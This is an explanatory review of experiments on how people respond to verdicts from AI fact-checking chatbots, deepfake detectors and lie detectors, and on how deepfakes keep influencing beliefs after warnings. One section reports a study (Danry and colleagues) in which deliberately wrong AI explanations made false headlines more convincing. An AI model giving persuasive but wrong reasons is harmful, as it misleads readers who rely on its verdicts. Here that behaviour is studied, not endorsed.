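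In the second experiment, participants chose one chatbot for all eight headlines. About 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Because the right-leaning chatbot made somewhat more mistakes, politics could still affect accuracy through the choice of chatbot.

These results apply best to claims that somebody has already checked. The false headlines came from fact-checking sites such as Snopes, and the researchers instructed the chatbots to cite such sites where possible, so in many conversations the chatbot may just have repeated a human verdict. By contrast, most of the major errors in Full Fact's trial occurred before its fact-checkers had published anything.

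### Why the two studies disagree

He and colleagues suggest three reasons why their chatbots helped and ChatGPT didn't. Their chatbots had instructions for fact-checking and could search the web, their headlines were all from the previous six months, and participants could talk to the chatbot instead of reading a screenshot. Recency and search are connected because a model without search has no information about events later than its training data, which DeVerna and colleagues describe as a "breaking news problem". In their study, true headlines tended to be newer than false ones, which may be why ChatGPT was unsure about so many of the true ones.

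A rough calculation can separate the quality of the verdicts from people's reactions to them. Suppose participants in the 2026 experiments had received ChatGPT's mix of verdicts from 2023 and reacted to each kind as they did to their own chatbots. The gap in trust between true and false headlines would have widened by about 0.3 points with the reactions from the first experiment and 0.9 with those from the second. Both gains are smaller than the better verdicts would produce, so poor verdicts explain part of the disagreement. The rest must come from how people reacted or how the researchers measured their reactions.

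Reactions differed most for false headlines that the machine correctly called false. Trust in these fell by about 0.8 points in the 2026 study, while belief did not fall in the 2023 study. The different outcome measures could partly explain this. Someone who moves from mild to complete distrust drops a point on the five-point trust scale but answers "No" both times to a question about belief. This would also help explain why even the human fact checks hardly lowered belief in false headlines.

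The 2026 design may exaggerate the changes in ratings. Participants rated the same headline before and after a conversation about its truth, so some may have changed their rating because they thought the researchers expected them to. No comparison group rated the headline twice without talking to a chatbot, so we can't tell how much ratings would have changed anyway. The earlier study avoids this problem by comparing separate groups.

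The study excluded between half and two thirds of recruits, in the groups with available figures, for failing an attention check. The check told people to answer "Yes" to a headline about a yellow sky, so anyone who clicked "Yes" to everything would have passed. Including such people would weaken every measured effect.

Neither study varied these features one at a time. The 2026 experiments are the better guide to current chatbots that search for evidence, but they don't show how much of the improvement is due to search, conversation or the question asked.

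### How often a chatbot has to be right

The figures from the first 2026 experiment allow a rough estimate of how accurate a chatbot must be to help more than it harms. A correct verdict adds 0.93 points of trust to a true headline or removes 0.78 from a false one. If all verdicts are correct, the gap in trust between true and false headlines therefore widens by 0.93 + 0.78 = 1.71 points. If all are wrong, it narrows by 0.96 + 0.45 = 1.41 points. With a as the share of verdicts that are correct, the change in the gap is:

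1.71a − 1.41(1 − a) = 3.12a − 1.41

The gap does not change when the AI's accuracy is about 45%, the break-even point. At 88%, roughly the accuracy of the chatbots in the experiment, the gap widens by about 1.34 points. With the second experiment's figures, the break-even point is 40%, and the gap widens by 1.55 points at 88% accuracy.

The calculation assumes that the chatbot is equally accurate on true and false headlines, never returns "unverifiable", and changes trust by the same amounts whichever headlines it misjudges. If participants exaggerated all their changes by the same proportion, the calculated gain would be too large, but the break-even accuracy would stay the same.

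If accuracy can differ between true and false headlines, the change in the gap is 1.89t + 1.23f − 1.41, where t is the accuracy on true headlines and f is the accuracy on false ones. An extra percentage point of accuracy on true headlines therefore widens the gap about one and a half times as much as an extra point on false ones. A chatbot that called every headline false would be correct on half the headlines in a balanced set, but it would narrow the gap by 0.18 points.

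The weakest assumption is that changes in trust stay constant. At 50% accuracy, the formula predicts a gain of 0.15 points, although verdicts from a coin toss contain no information about which headlines are true. It predicts this gain because participants were reluctant to accept false headlines that the chatbot called true. They could read the chatbot's reasons and sources, which a coin toss wouldn't provide. The chatbots also tended to repeat the same verdict on a given headline, so their mistakes were concentrated on particular headlines. A less accurate chatbot would make mistakes on other headlines too, and people might accept those more or less readily. The estimate at 88% is much safer than the break-even figure because it is close to what the experiment observed.

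A more persuasive chatbot could also need to be more accurate for its help to offset its harm, if the added persuasiveness increased the influence of its wrong answers more than that of its right ones. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, a study of 80 crowdworkers by Si, Goyal and colleagues, found that language models helped the workers check claims except when the models were convincingly wrong.

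### Accurate headlines that lose trust

Both chatbot studies found the tainted truth effect, in which a wrong or overbroad warning makes people believe accurate content less. In earlier experiments cited by He and colleagues, people also followed erroneous warning labels, so the effect doesn't depend on conversation with a chatbot.

A wrong verdict may affect belief more than sharing. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, labeling true headlines as false lowered people's belief in them but had no significant effect on their willingness to share them. The experiment included only four such headlines, though, so it could easily have missed a small effect on sharing.

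The effect matters most where false items are rare. Suppose a platform runs a chatbot over 1,000 headlines, of which 20 are false, and shows readers only its "False" verdicts. At 88% accuracy, the chatbot flags about 18 false headlines and about 118 true ones. If each verdict changes trust as in the first 2026 experiment, average trust falls by 0.69 points for false headlines and by 0.12 for true ones. The gap in trust between true and false headlines widens by 0.57 points, which makes the scheme appear to work even though nearly seven true headlines lose trust for every false one that does.

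Showing the "True" verdicts as well would change the balance and help readers overall, because about 862 accurate headlines would each gain 0.93 points. It wouldn't help with the 118 accurate headlines that still carried a "False" verdict. If one of them reported that the local airport had closed because of flooding, some travellers would set out for it anyway.

### Estimates about deepfake videos

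In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (2021), Groh, Epstein and colleagues tested what happens when people see a detector's estimate after making their own judgment. Their second experiment had 9,492 participants, most of them visitors to a public website. The results below come from the 304 people the researchers recruited and paid.

Participants watched ten-second clips of unknown actors and used a slider to show how confident they were that each clip was a deepfake or real. They then saw the probability of a deepfake estimated by the model that had won a major detection contest, and could move the slider again. Half of the 50 clips in the main set were deepfakes, and participants knew this.

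The model's estimates raised participants' accuracy from 66% to 73%. The model alone classified 80% of these clips correctly, but 65% of the full collection of 4,000 they came from. Participants changed their confidence in 24% of trials, and in 12% they crossed the midpoint between "real" and "fake".

People's accuracy rose by 10.4 points on the 40 clips that the model classified correctly and fell by 2.7 points on the ten where it was wrong or undecided. The second figure is weak evidence about the effect of wrong verdicts, because the published proportions imply that the model was undecided on about seven of the ten, with an estimate of 50%, and classified only three deepfakes as real. One of those three was a very blurry clip that the model gave a 28% chance of being fake. Accuracy on that clip fell by 18 points, about two thirds of the total fall across the ten clips if each counts equally.

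Groh and colleagues also showed participants deepfakes of two political leaders, which they analysed separately. The model gave the Kim Jong-un video a 2% chance of being fake and the Vladimir Putin video an 8% chance. After participants saw these estimates, the share who correctly identified the deepfake fell from 56% to 34% for Kim and from 70% to 55% for Putin.

The researchers suggest that the model failed because it was trained on face swaps, while these videos used lip-syncing. Participants could consider whether the leader spoke English or would say such things, but the model analysed only faces. Some people therefore gave up a correct judgement based on relevant knowledge for an estimate made without it. A resident who knows that the real terminal's roof differs from the one in the airport picture could make the same mistake by accepting a detector's verdict that the picture is real.

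How often the model must be right to break even depends heavily on the size of these losses. If the average loss from a wrong estimate is 2.7 points, as on the ten clips, the model would need to be right only about 21% of the time to help on average, but if it is 18.5 points, as for the two leaders, that rises to about 64%. Two videos are too few for a reliable figure, but they show why the average loss on mostly undecided estimates is a poor guide to the harm from confident mistakes.

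People also gained less from the model than they could have. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, reanalysed the deepfake data to estimate how well an ideal decision-maker could do with different information. Using only the model's estimates, it could achieve about 65% of the possible improvement over having no information. It could achieve about 15% using participants' own judgements, and about 30% using the judgements they made after seeing the model's estimates. The standard is demanding because the ideal decision-maker knows how reliable the model is on these clips, which participants did not.

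*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reluctance across ten datasets, including these deepfakes, the 2023 headlines, medical images and online reviews. When the AI was right and the person's first judgement was wrong, the person adopted the AI's answer in 34% of cases. When the AI was wrong and the person had been right, the person gave up the correct answer in 20% of cases.

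People were only somewhat more willing to follow good advice than bad. They still benefited, mainly because correct advice was more common. In 100 cases, the AI would disagree with them correctly about 21 times and wrongly about 13 times. At those acceptance rates, people would gain about seven correct answers and lose about three.

Whether people or algorithms are better at spotting fakes could depend on the kind of media. *Is this real?* found that an algorithm identified deepfake face images much better than people, who did no better than chance, but that people did better than a different algorithm on deepfake videos. It would make sense to follow the first algorithm but not the second, and someone shown only their verdicts would not know this.

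Participants in the deepfake experiment also knew that half of the clips were fake, which gave them a reason for suspicion that people often lack. In *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), viewers who had not been told to look for deepfakes were right only 51% of the time. An accurate estimate could help such viewers even more than it helped the experiment's participants.

### When the machine can't decide

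The two chatbot studies found that an undecided verdict can change what people believe, even though it leaves the judgement to them. The change was not always in the same direction.

In the 2023 experiment, ChatGPT's unsure answers raised belief in false headlines by 9 points and willingness to share them by nearly 10, but had almost no effect on belief in true headlines. In the two 2026 experiments, a verdict of "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines both times, while trust in true headlines fell in one and rose slightly in the other. Not all of these changes were statistically significant.

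The wording may explain part of the conflict. ChatGPT often wrote that something was possible but that it had no information about whether it had happened. A reader could take "possible" as mild support. When a chatbot that has just searched the web starts its answer with "unverifiable", the word suggests that it looked for evidence and found none. This is a guess, because the studies didn't compare the two wordings on the same headlines. The small number of headlines could explain the 2023 result equally well.

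How an undecided verdict should affect belief depends on how often true and false headlines receive one. ChatGPT gave undecided verdicts on 13 true headlines and only two false ones. Anyone who knew this should have become more confident in a headline after an undecided verdict, because 13 of the 15 such headlines (87%) were true. Participants didn't know this, and they don't seem to have guessed it, since their belief in the 13 true headlines hardly changed.

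A different machine could reverse the pattern. If a chatbot searches many news sites and finds no report of a major event that supposedly happened yesterday, that is some evidence that the event didn't happen. The same result means very little if the event supposedly happened ten minutes ago. Someone who asks about the flooded airport therefore also needs to know why the chatbot can't decide.

The 2026 figures can also indicate when a chatbot should answer "unverifiable" rather than give a doubtful verdict. In the first experiment, "unverifiable" changed trust in true and false headlines by similar amounts, so using it for every headline would narrow the gap in trust between them by 0.14 points. A definite verdict does better if the chatbot is right more than about 41% of the time. In the second experiment, "unverifiable" widened the gap by 0.85 points, so a definite verdict does better only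 if the chatbot is right more than about 66% of the time. These thresholds depend on the same assumptions as the break-even calculation and are based on a small number of undecided verdicts. If a chatbot is right 60% of the time about a certain kind of claim, it should give a verdict according to the first experiment but answer "unverifiable" according to the second.

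## When people accept or reject the AI's verdict

Suppose a reader judges 60% of pictures correctly, a machine judges 85% correctly, and their errors are independent, meaning the machine is equally accurate on the pictures the reader gets right and those the reader gets wrong. In 100 pictures, the machine is right and the reader wrong on 34 (0.85 × 0.40), while the reader is right and the machine wrong on nine (0.15 × 0.60). They disagree on 43 pictures, and the machine is right on 79% of those.

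If this reader always deferred to the AI, they would be right 85% of the time. But Berger and colleagues found that real readers deferred only 34% of the time when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong. At those rates, this reader would be right about 70% of the time.

The advice to defer to the machine holds even if the reader and the machine tend to make the same mistakes. They disagree less often in that case, but the machine is still right about 25 more pictures in every 100 than the reader, so it must be right in most of their disagreements.

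### When to overrule the machine

Averages are a poor guide when the reader knows something special about an item. With m as the machine's chance of being right about an item of this kind, and r as the reader's, the odds in a disagreement are:

odds that the machine is right = [m / (1 − m)] ÷ [r / (1 − r)]

In the example, the odds are 5.7 ÷ 1.5, or about 3.8 to 1, which is the same 79%. The reader should overrule the machine when r is higher than m. Someone who was in the airport terminal when it flooded might have a 99% chance of being right about the flood. If a chatbot with 85% accuracy then calls the flood a hoax, the chatbot has about a 5% chance of being right.

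The witness has no such advantage over a detector that judges whether a picture of the flood is authentic, unless they took the picture.

When few pictures are fake, readers have another reason to resist a "fake" verdict. Suppose only 2% of pictures are fake, and the reader and the machine are each as accurate on fakes as on real pictures. The machine is still right in 79% of all disagreements. But it is right only about 7% of the time when it labels a picture fake and the reader thinks it is real, and more than 99% of the time when it labels a picture real and the reader suspects a fake. The reader should therefore readily accept a "real" verdict and treat a "fake" verdict as a reason to look further.

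Overruling the AI only on the pictures a reader can judge well brings a small gain. Suppose a reader is right 95% of the time about the one picture in ten that shows a familiar place, and 56% of the time about the rest. If they overrule the AI only on familiar places, their accuracy rises from the 85% they would get by always following it to 86%. If they also feel sure about 20 unfamiliar pictures in every 100, and rely on their own judgement for those too, their accuracy falls to about 80%. Feeling certain is a weak sign of being right, as Chen and Goh's results for deepfakes showed.

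### Stated accuracy and stated confidence

A tool can help readers by stating its overall accuracy and its confidence in each verdict. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of information with a fictitious lie detector. The 373 participants each judged ten written accounts of events such as surgery or a car accident, half of them deceptive. Each account appeared with the AI's supposed verdict, on a scale from −50 (a confident "lie") to +50 (a confident "truth"). One group learned that the AI was right 89% of the time, the other 54%, and the verdicts matched those rates. Participants gave their own answers on the same scale.

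People stayed closer to the verdicts of the more accurate AI. When it called an account a lie, their ratings were on average 17 points closer to "truth" than the AI's rating, compared with 22 points for the less accurate AI. When the AIs called an account true, people's ratings were closer to "lie" by only three points for the more accurate AI and eight for the less accurate one. Participants also departed further from more confident verdicts, especially confident accusations of lying.

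Part of this last result comes from how the researchers measured disagreement. Someone who leaves the slider at zero has not taken a side, but is five points away from a hesitant verdict of −5 and 45 points away from a confident verdict of −45. Loconte and colleagues also measured the size of the departures regardless of direction. By that measure, departures grew with the AI's confidence for accusations but not for verdicts of "truth". For the more accurate AI, they did not differ between confidence levels.

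The researchers assigned confidence levels at random in this experiment, so a high-confidence verdict was no more likely to be right than a low-confidence one. Participants lost nothing by ignoring the confidence level, although they couldn't have known that.

People lost accuracy by departing from the better AI's verdicts. Loconte and colleagues measured accuracy with the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen truthful account gets a higher truthfulness rating than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The better AI alone had an AUC of 0.90, while people who saw its verdicts reached 0.76. People who saw the weaker AI's verdicts reached 0.57, not significantly better than the 0.54 that AI reached alone.

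Some participants must have reversed the AI's verdicts, including too many correct ones, because caution alone can't explain the drop in AUC from 0.90 to 0.76. If participants had always agreed with the better AI about whether an account was true, they would have rated 89% of truthful accounts above zero and 89% of lies below it. The AUC would then have been at least 0.79 (0.89 × 0.89), however unsure they were.

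Many participants seem to have overestimated themselves. On a scale from 1 ("the algorithm is better") to 10 ("I am better"), people who knew that the AI was right 89% of the time rated themselves 6 on average. Earlier research cited by Loconte and colleagues found that people detect lies about as well as they would by guessing. Participants who rated themselves higher tended to depart further from the AI's verdict.

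People responded to confidence in the opposite way in a different task. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked participants to choose between using an AI's verdict on a factual claim and doing more research. Participants used 63% of the verdicts with a high certainty score and 47% of those with a low one. Certainty was again unrelated to accuracy, so it misled people in this experiment. Neither study shows how people would respond to a tool with reliable confidence scores.

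### People who ask for a verdict

Platform labels appear whether or not people want them, while detection websites give verdicts only to people who ask. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024), 2,040 people each judged one written statement about someone's weekend plans. They knew that half of the statements were lies and that accusing an author could cost the author a bonus. They earned 50 pence for a correct judgement.

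The researchers had trained this lie detector on similar statements, and it was right 67% of the time. Without it, people were right 46% of the time and called only 19% of statements lies. One group saw the detector's verdict automatically. Another group could buy the verdict for five pence, and 31% of them did.

| | Saw the verdict automatically | Bought the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a "lie" verdict | 40% | 85% |
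| Followed a "truth" verdict | 87% | 94% |
| Judged correctly overall | 56% | 58% |

People who bought the verdict may have treated "lie" verdicts differently from those who saw them automatically because different kinds of people choose to buy. Suppose that 31% of the people who saw the verdict automatically would have bought it, and that they reacted to it as the buyers did. The remaining 69% would then have made an accusation about 20% of the time after a "lie" verdict and 16% of the time after a "truth" verdict, so the verdict would have had little effect on them. von Schenk and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the overall accusation rates.

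People who bought the verdict don't seem to have been much more inclined to accuse others in the first place. In another group, the researchers let people request the verdict but then withheld it. Those who had requested it made accusations 28% of the time, compared with 21% for those who had not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

People had some reason to be more reluctant to follow "lie" verdicts than "truth" verdicts. Based on the detector's error rates, its "truth" verdicts were right about 73% of the time and its "lie" verdicts about 63%. A wrong accusation could also cost an innocent author money, so someone who refused to accuse was not necessarily misjudging the detector.

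If the same pattern holds for pictures, a wrong verdict from a checking tool would mislead a larger share of the people who see it than a wrong platform label would. But lie detection is only an analogue, and the pattern may not carry over, for several reasons. Calling a flood picture fake, unlike calling someone a liar, usually accuses nobody in particular. People tend to believe what others tell them about their lives, but Pfänder and Altay found that they lean towards doubt when they judge news. In the chatbot experiments by He and colleagues, people were not generally reluctant to accept that a headline was false. The small fee may matter too, because a free tool could attract people less committed to following its answer.

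### Explanations and evidence

Chatbots usually give reasons for their verdicts, and some also link to sources. The reasons can help a reader notice a mistake, but they can also make it more convincing.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared ways to help people check an AI's work. Their 162 participants reviewed 15 answers that an AI had apparently extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers had replaced an average of 30% of the correct answers with plausible false ones. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages whose wording best matched the answer, and a third saw only an explanation by a language model. The table shows estimates of how many right and wrong answers each group accepted, based on the published averages for acceptance and accuracy.

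| Support | Time per correct judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 91% | 26% | 86% |
| Retrieved passages | 33 seconds | 84% | 19% | 83% |
| Model-written explanation | 25 seconds | 98% | 60% | 81% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the groups made different mistakes. People shown explanations accepted nearly everything, including more than half of the wrong answers. People shown passages caught more errors but also rejected more correct answers, perhaps because three passages did not always contain enough information to confirm them.

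The best kind of support therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people kept accepting answers at these rates, explanations would lead to higher overall accuracy than passages when fewer than about 26% of the answers were wrong, and higher accuracy than the full article when fewer than about 18% were. Even then, people given explanations would miss most of the errors, which is a serious drawback if the purpose of checking is to find them.

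The experiment probably exaggerates the danger of explanations from current chatbots. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify every answer, even the wrong ones. It still pointed out errors sometimes, and an AI told to look for mistakes would probably have pointed out more.

Participants who read explanations also trusted the AI that had produced the answers more than the other groups did. They rated it 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the full-article group and 4.3 for the passage group. But they did not trust the explanations themselves any more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages. Irons and colleagues suggest that accepting more answers may lead people to infer that the AI is accurate and then become less critical.

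In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, by contrast, explanations did not clearly increase the use of wrong verdicts. Each of the 208 participants assessed an AI's verdicts on eight claims. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Everyone could open two documents that the AI had used as evidence. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, others saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the rest saw neither. Overall, participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. They used 39% of the wrong verdicts with an explanation of the verdict, 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty and 36% with neither. These differences were not statistically significant, though the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

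The results may differ because participants in this study could compare the explanation with the documents beside it, while those who saw explanations in the study by Irons and colleagues had no access to the article. Some participants reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations. But explanations also made people less likely to check the evidence. Of those who had an explanation, 55% to 57% opened all the evidence, compared with 83% of those who did not.

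The tasks also differed. Warren and colleagues asked people to choose between using the verdict and doing more research. Choosing more research is an easier way to express doubt than declaring the verdict wrong. In a pilot, the researchers had asked participants whether each claim was true, but they often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI.

People may also use evidence less outside the laboratory. In this experiment, the documents were one click away on the same page, and the instructions described them as reasonably reliable. Almost two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that the paper cites, only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside sources. A chatbot that lists its sources at the bottom of an answer may therefore protect people much less than one that shows the relevant passages.

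A wrong verdict can be more persuasive when it comes with an explanation. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* with 1,192 Americans. About half judged news headlines, and the rest judged trivia. Participants rated each statement on a five-point scale, saw an AI's feedback and could then change their rating. Half of the feedback was wrong. Some participants saw only "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model.

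When the AI labeled false headlines "TRUE" without giving a reason, belief in them rose by 0.71 points, and adding a reason raised it by a further 0.32. Reasons also strengthened the effect of wrong "FALSE" verdicts on true headlines. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected from being misled. People who said they knew more about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a wrong explanation.

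The title's comparison with honest AI has weaker support. Danry and colleagues found that wrong explanations changed ratings more than correct ones did, but they had not planned this analysis in advance. Wrong explanations also had more room to change ratings. If someone already rates a true headline at 4, a correct explanation can raise that rating by only one point, while a wrong one can lower it by three.

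Wrong explanations raised belief in false headlines less when the stated reason would not have proved the verdict even if it were true. Suppose a chatbot tells the family member that the picture of the flooded terminal is authentic because the airport closed on Tuesday. The closure may be real, but it doesn't show that the picture came from a camera. Looking for this kind of gap is useful because a reader can do it without knowing whether the stated fact is true.

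The researchers generated several explanations for each statement and selected among them for relevance and quality, so the ones they used were better than typical GPT-3 output. Current models can write much better explanations, which may make people more likely to believe their wrong verdicts. But these models also make fewer mistakes, and the experiment can't show which change matters more.

### Who is said to have issued the verdict

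A label's effect can also depend on its stated source. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* reports an experiment from May 2023 with 2,049 American users of Facebook and Twitter. Each person saw eight posts, half of them false. One group saw no warnings. In the other groups, every false post carried a warning attributed to an AI tool, fact-checkers, other users or the platform.

All four warnings lowered trust in the false posts. On a scale from −1 to +1, trust fell by 0.14 when the warning came from AI, 0.12 when it came from fact-checkers, 0.11 from other users and 0.10 from the platform. These differences were small and not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The AI warning did no better than the fact-checker or platform warnings at reducing intentions to share the posts, and the effect of warnings from other users on sharing intentions was too small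 to be clear.

The source of the warning mattered more to people who distrusted news organisations. In this group, the AI warning lowered trust in false posts by 0.47 standard deviations, more than twice the effect of warnings from fact-checkers (0.21) or other users (0.20). The platform's warning had no significant effect. The AI warning worked about as well whether or not people trusted the news, while the other three worked less well on people who distrusted it. An AI label might therefore persuade some readers who dismiss fact-checkers.

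Earlier results were less favourable to AI. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) suggests one reason is that people were used to warnings from fact-checkers and had a better idea of how accurate those were. Chatbots have since made AI far more familiar, which could explain why AI warnings did better in 2023. But no study has repeated the same experiment over time, so differences in the posts and in what the researchers measured could also explain it.

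Every warning in the 2023 experiment was correct, so greater influence always helped. Real labels can be wrong, and greater influence would make those errors more harmful. *Fact Checking Chatbot* (2024), a study of fact-checking in messaging apps, found that people followed labels attributed to AI more than those attributed to other sources, and warns that they may more easily fall for a mistaken AI label. Readers should treat a label's source only as a clue to its accuracy. Fact-checkers and detectors can have very different error rates, so it would be a mistake to trust their labels equally just because these experiments made them equally accurate.

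### Combining separate judgements

The methods described so far show people the machine's verdict and leave them to decide how much weight to give it. Berger and colleagues propose a procedure, called a hybrid confirmation tree, that avoids this decision. One person and the AI judge an item separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the item without seeing the AI's verdict, and that person's answer is final.

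If all errors are independent and both people have the same accuracy r, the procedure's accuracy is:

r × m + r² × (1 − m) + r × (1 − r) × m

The three terms cover the cases where the first reader and the AI are both right, where both readers are right and the AI is wrong, and where the first reader is wrong but the second reader and the AI are right. If each reader is right 60% of the time and the AI 85% of the time, the terms add up to an accuracy of about 77%. That is better than the 70% a reader would reach by treating the AI's verdict as people usually do, but worse than the 85% from always following the AI.

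With a machine this accurate, the procedure beats the machine alone only if readers are right more than about 70% of the time. Xue and colleagues found that people classified only 62.5% of short clips correctly. The procedure is therefore most attractive when readers are fairly good judges, or when someone has a reason not to rely on the machine alone.

Berger and colleagues tested the idea on the same ten datasets, which contain more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. For each case, they paired people who had judged it without AI and worked out the decision the procedure would have produced. They then compared the procedure's accuracy with that of people who had seen the AI's advice.

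The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.5 percentage points. The gain was 4.6 points for deepfakes, with an uncertainty range of 1.1 to 7.8. For headlines it was 3.0 points, but the range was −4.2 to 9.9, so there may have been no gain. Berger and colleagues also counted ChatGPT's many undecided answers as wrong, so the headline result is a poor test of how the procedure would work with a tool that can answer "unsure".

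The gain came from accepting more of the AI's correct answers. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of cases, about twice the rate at which people who saw the AI's advice followed it. But the procedure was worse at stopping the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person rejected the AI's answer in only 47% of cases, compared with 80% for people who saw its advice. The procedure still did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. If the AI were often wrong, the procedure could do worse than showing people the advice.

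Explanations did not usually make advised readers as accurate as the procedure. In the four datasets that allowed a comparison, the procedure was more accurate than people given 11 of the 16 versions of advice that included explanations or other information about the AI. It did worse in three versions of a task that involved spotting fake hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time and people without help were right only 51% of the time. Its largest loss, six points, was to a version that told people how accurate the AI was. Telling people the AI's accuracy may therefore help a great deal when the AI is much better than they are.

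Part of the procedure's advantage may come simply from adding another person. It needed a second judgement for 42% of the deepfakes and 48% of the headlines, while each person who saw advice worked alone. A fairer comparison would give the people who saw advice a second opinion too. Nobody in these datasets used the procedure, so the results can't show whether people would take as much care if they knew that someone else might make the final decision.

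The family with the airport picture could use a version of it. One relative would decide whether the picture looks authentic before running the detector and, if the results differed, would ask another relative without revealing either one. This would help only if the second relative judged the picture on a separate basis. If both had read the same convincing caption in the group chat, they would probably make the same mistake, and the family would reject a correct result from the detector by two to one.

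## How deepfakes keep their influence after a warning and how doubt spreads to real footage

A fake video can keep affecting people's beliefs even after they accept a verdict that it is fake. Psychologists call this lasting effect of false information "continued influence". Warnings can also make people doubt real footage, and anyone it embarrasses can exploit that doubt.

### Why accepting a verdict may not be enough

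People who are certain that a video is fake should go back to what they believed before seeing it, but they often don't. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) describe two explanations for this in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*.

According to one account, people build a mental model of an event, a connected story of what happened and why. A correction removes part of the story and leaves an uncomfortable gap, so people keep using the discredited part until they have a replacement. Suppose the family with the airport picture knows that the airport cancelled all its flights on Tuesday. A flood would explain that. Learning that AI generated the picture doesn't give the family another explanation for the cancellations, the way news of an air traffic controllers' strike would, so a flood remains the easiest answer.

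The other explanation is that people change their beliefs more readily when they trust the source of the new information, and a warning from an unknown source may seem no more reliable than a convincing video.

Some remaining influence is also reasonable, because few people are certain that a warning is right. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 50% chance that an official took a bribe, then watches a video of him confessing. The video carries a deepfake warning, which the viewer considers 80% likely to be correct. If a real confession would raise the viewer's estimate to 95% and a fake one would leave it at 50%, the new estimate should be 59% (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 95). To show that people are making a mistake, an experiment therefore has to check whether they believed the warning.

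### A staged confession

For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made their own videos so that no participant could have seen them before. In their first two experiments, Americans read a short introduction to John Carter, a fictional local government official. They then watched a 60-second clip, apparently from a hidden camera in a bar, in which he admitted taking a bribe. An actor played Carter in the real version. For the deepfake, the researchers replaced that actor's face with another actor's. For the control video, they covered the incriminating words in the real version with slot machine noise, so viewers had no evidence of guilt or innocence.

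Before watching the video, some participants read a specific warning that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a generic warning to "be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". Both warnings came with a short explanation of deepfakes. After the video, participants rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime and whether the video was a deepfake, each on a scale from −3 ("definitely not") to 3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

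The first experiment had 175 participants. Those who saw the deepfake after a specific warning rated Carter's guilt at 0.87 on average, compared with −0.40 for those who saw the control video. The deepfake viewers also considered him less suitable for public office. Everyone who saw the deepfake had been warned, so this experiment couldn't show how much the warning helped.

Of the 75 people who received the warning, 52 agreed that the video was fake. Their average guilt rating was also 0.87, and 28 of them said they thought Carter was guilty because of what the video showed. But the 52 seem to include people who thought only that the video might be fake, because Clark and Lewandowsky combined "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" when they coded the answers. Those people had some reason to keep treating the video as evidence.

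The second experiment, with 275 participants, compared both warnings on both versions of the video.

| Video | Warning | Guilt rating | Fakeness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 | 0.27 |
| Deepfake | Generic | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Deepfake | Specific | 0.62 | 1.88 |
| Real | None | 2.18 | 0.33 |
| Real | Generic | 1.49 | −0.18 |
| Real | Specific | 1.29 | 0.97 |

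Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating 2.43 points above the control. The specific warning reduced that effect by 1.52 points, or about 63%. Among the 47 people who saw the deepfake after either warning and agreed that it was fake, the average guilt rating was 0.43, still significantly higher than the control.

The third experiment used a different story and a newer kind of deepfake. In September 2024, 223 people in the UK watched a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confess to her followers that somebody had seen her eating meat. A generative AI system made the fake version from a three-minute recording of the actor. Viewers who saw the fake after a specific warning rated the claim that she had been seen eating a burger at 1.04 on average, while viewers who saw the real video without a warning rated it at 2.00. The 30 who agreed that the video was fake rated it at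 0.67 on average. This experiment had no control video, so it is unclear how people would have rated the claim without hearing the confession.

Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that using a fictional person in a fictional deepfake makes the results harder to interpret. Some participants may have called Carter guilty as film viewers might call a character guilty, while knowing the crime was acted. Their written explanations showed no sign of this, but the researchers did not ask about it directly. Participants also knew almost nothing else about Carter. A real official would have a public record and could deny the accusation, so people would have more than the video to judge by. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a deepfake can keep some influence after a warning than of how much it would keep outside the laboratory.

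### Warnings combined with attacks on the witness

Spearing and colleagues tested whether a warning would work better if people also had reason to distrust the person in the video. Each of their two experiments had 1,250 participants in the UK, who read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake of a podcast guest who claimed to have seen a local politician driving the car. The control group judged the case from the written account alone.

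Before watching the video, some viewers read a warning that it had been flagged as a deepfake "and therefore the content is likely to be false". The warning lowered ratings of Whittaker's guilt in both experiments, but viewers who read it still thought him guiltier than the control group did.

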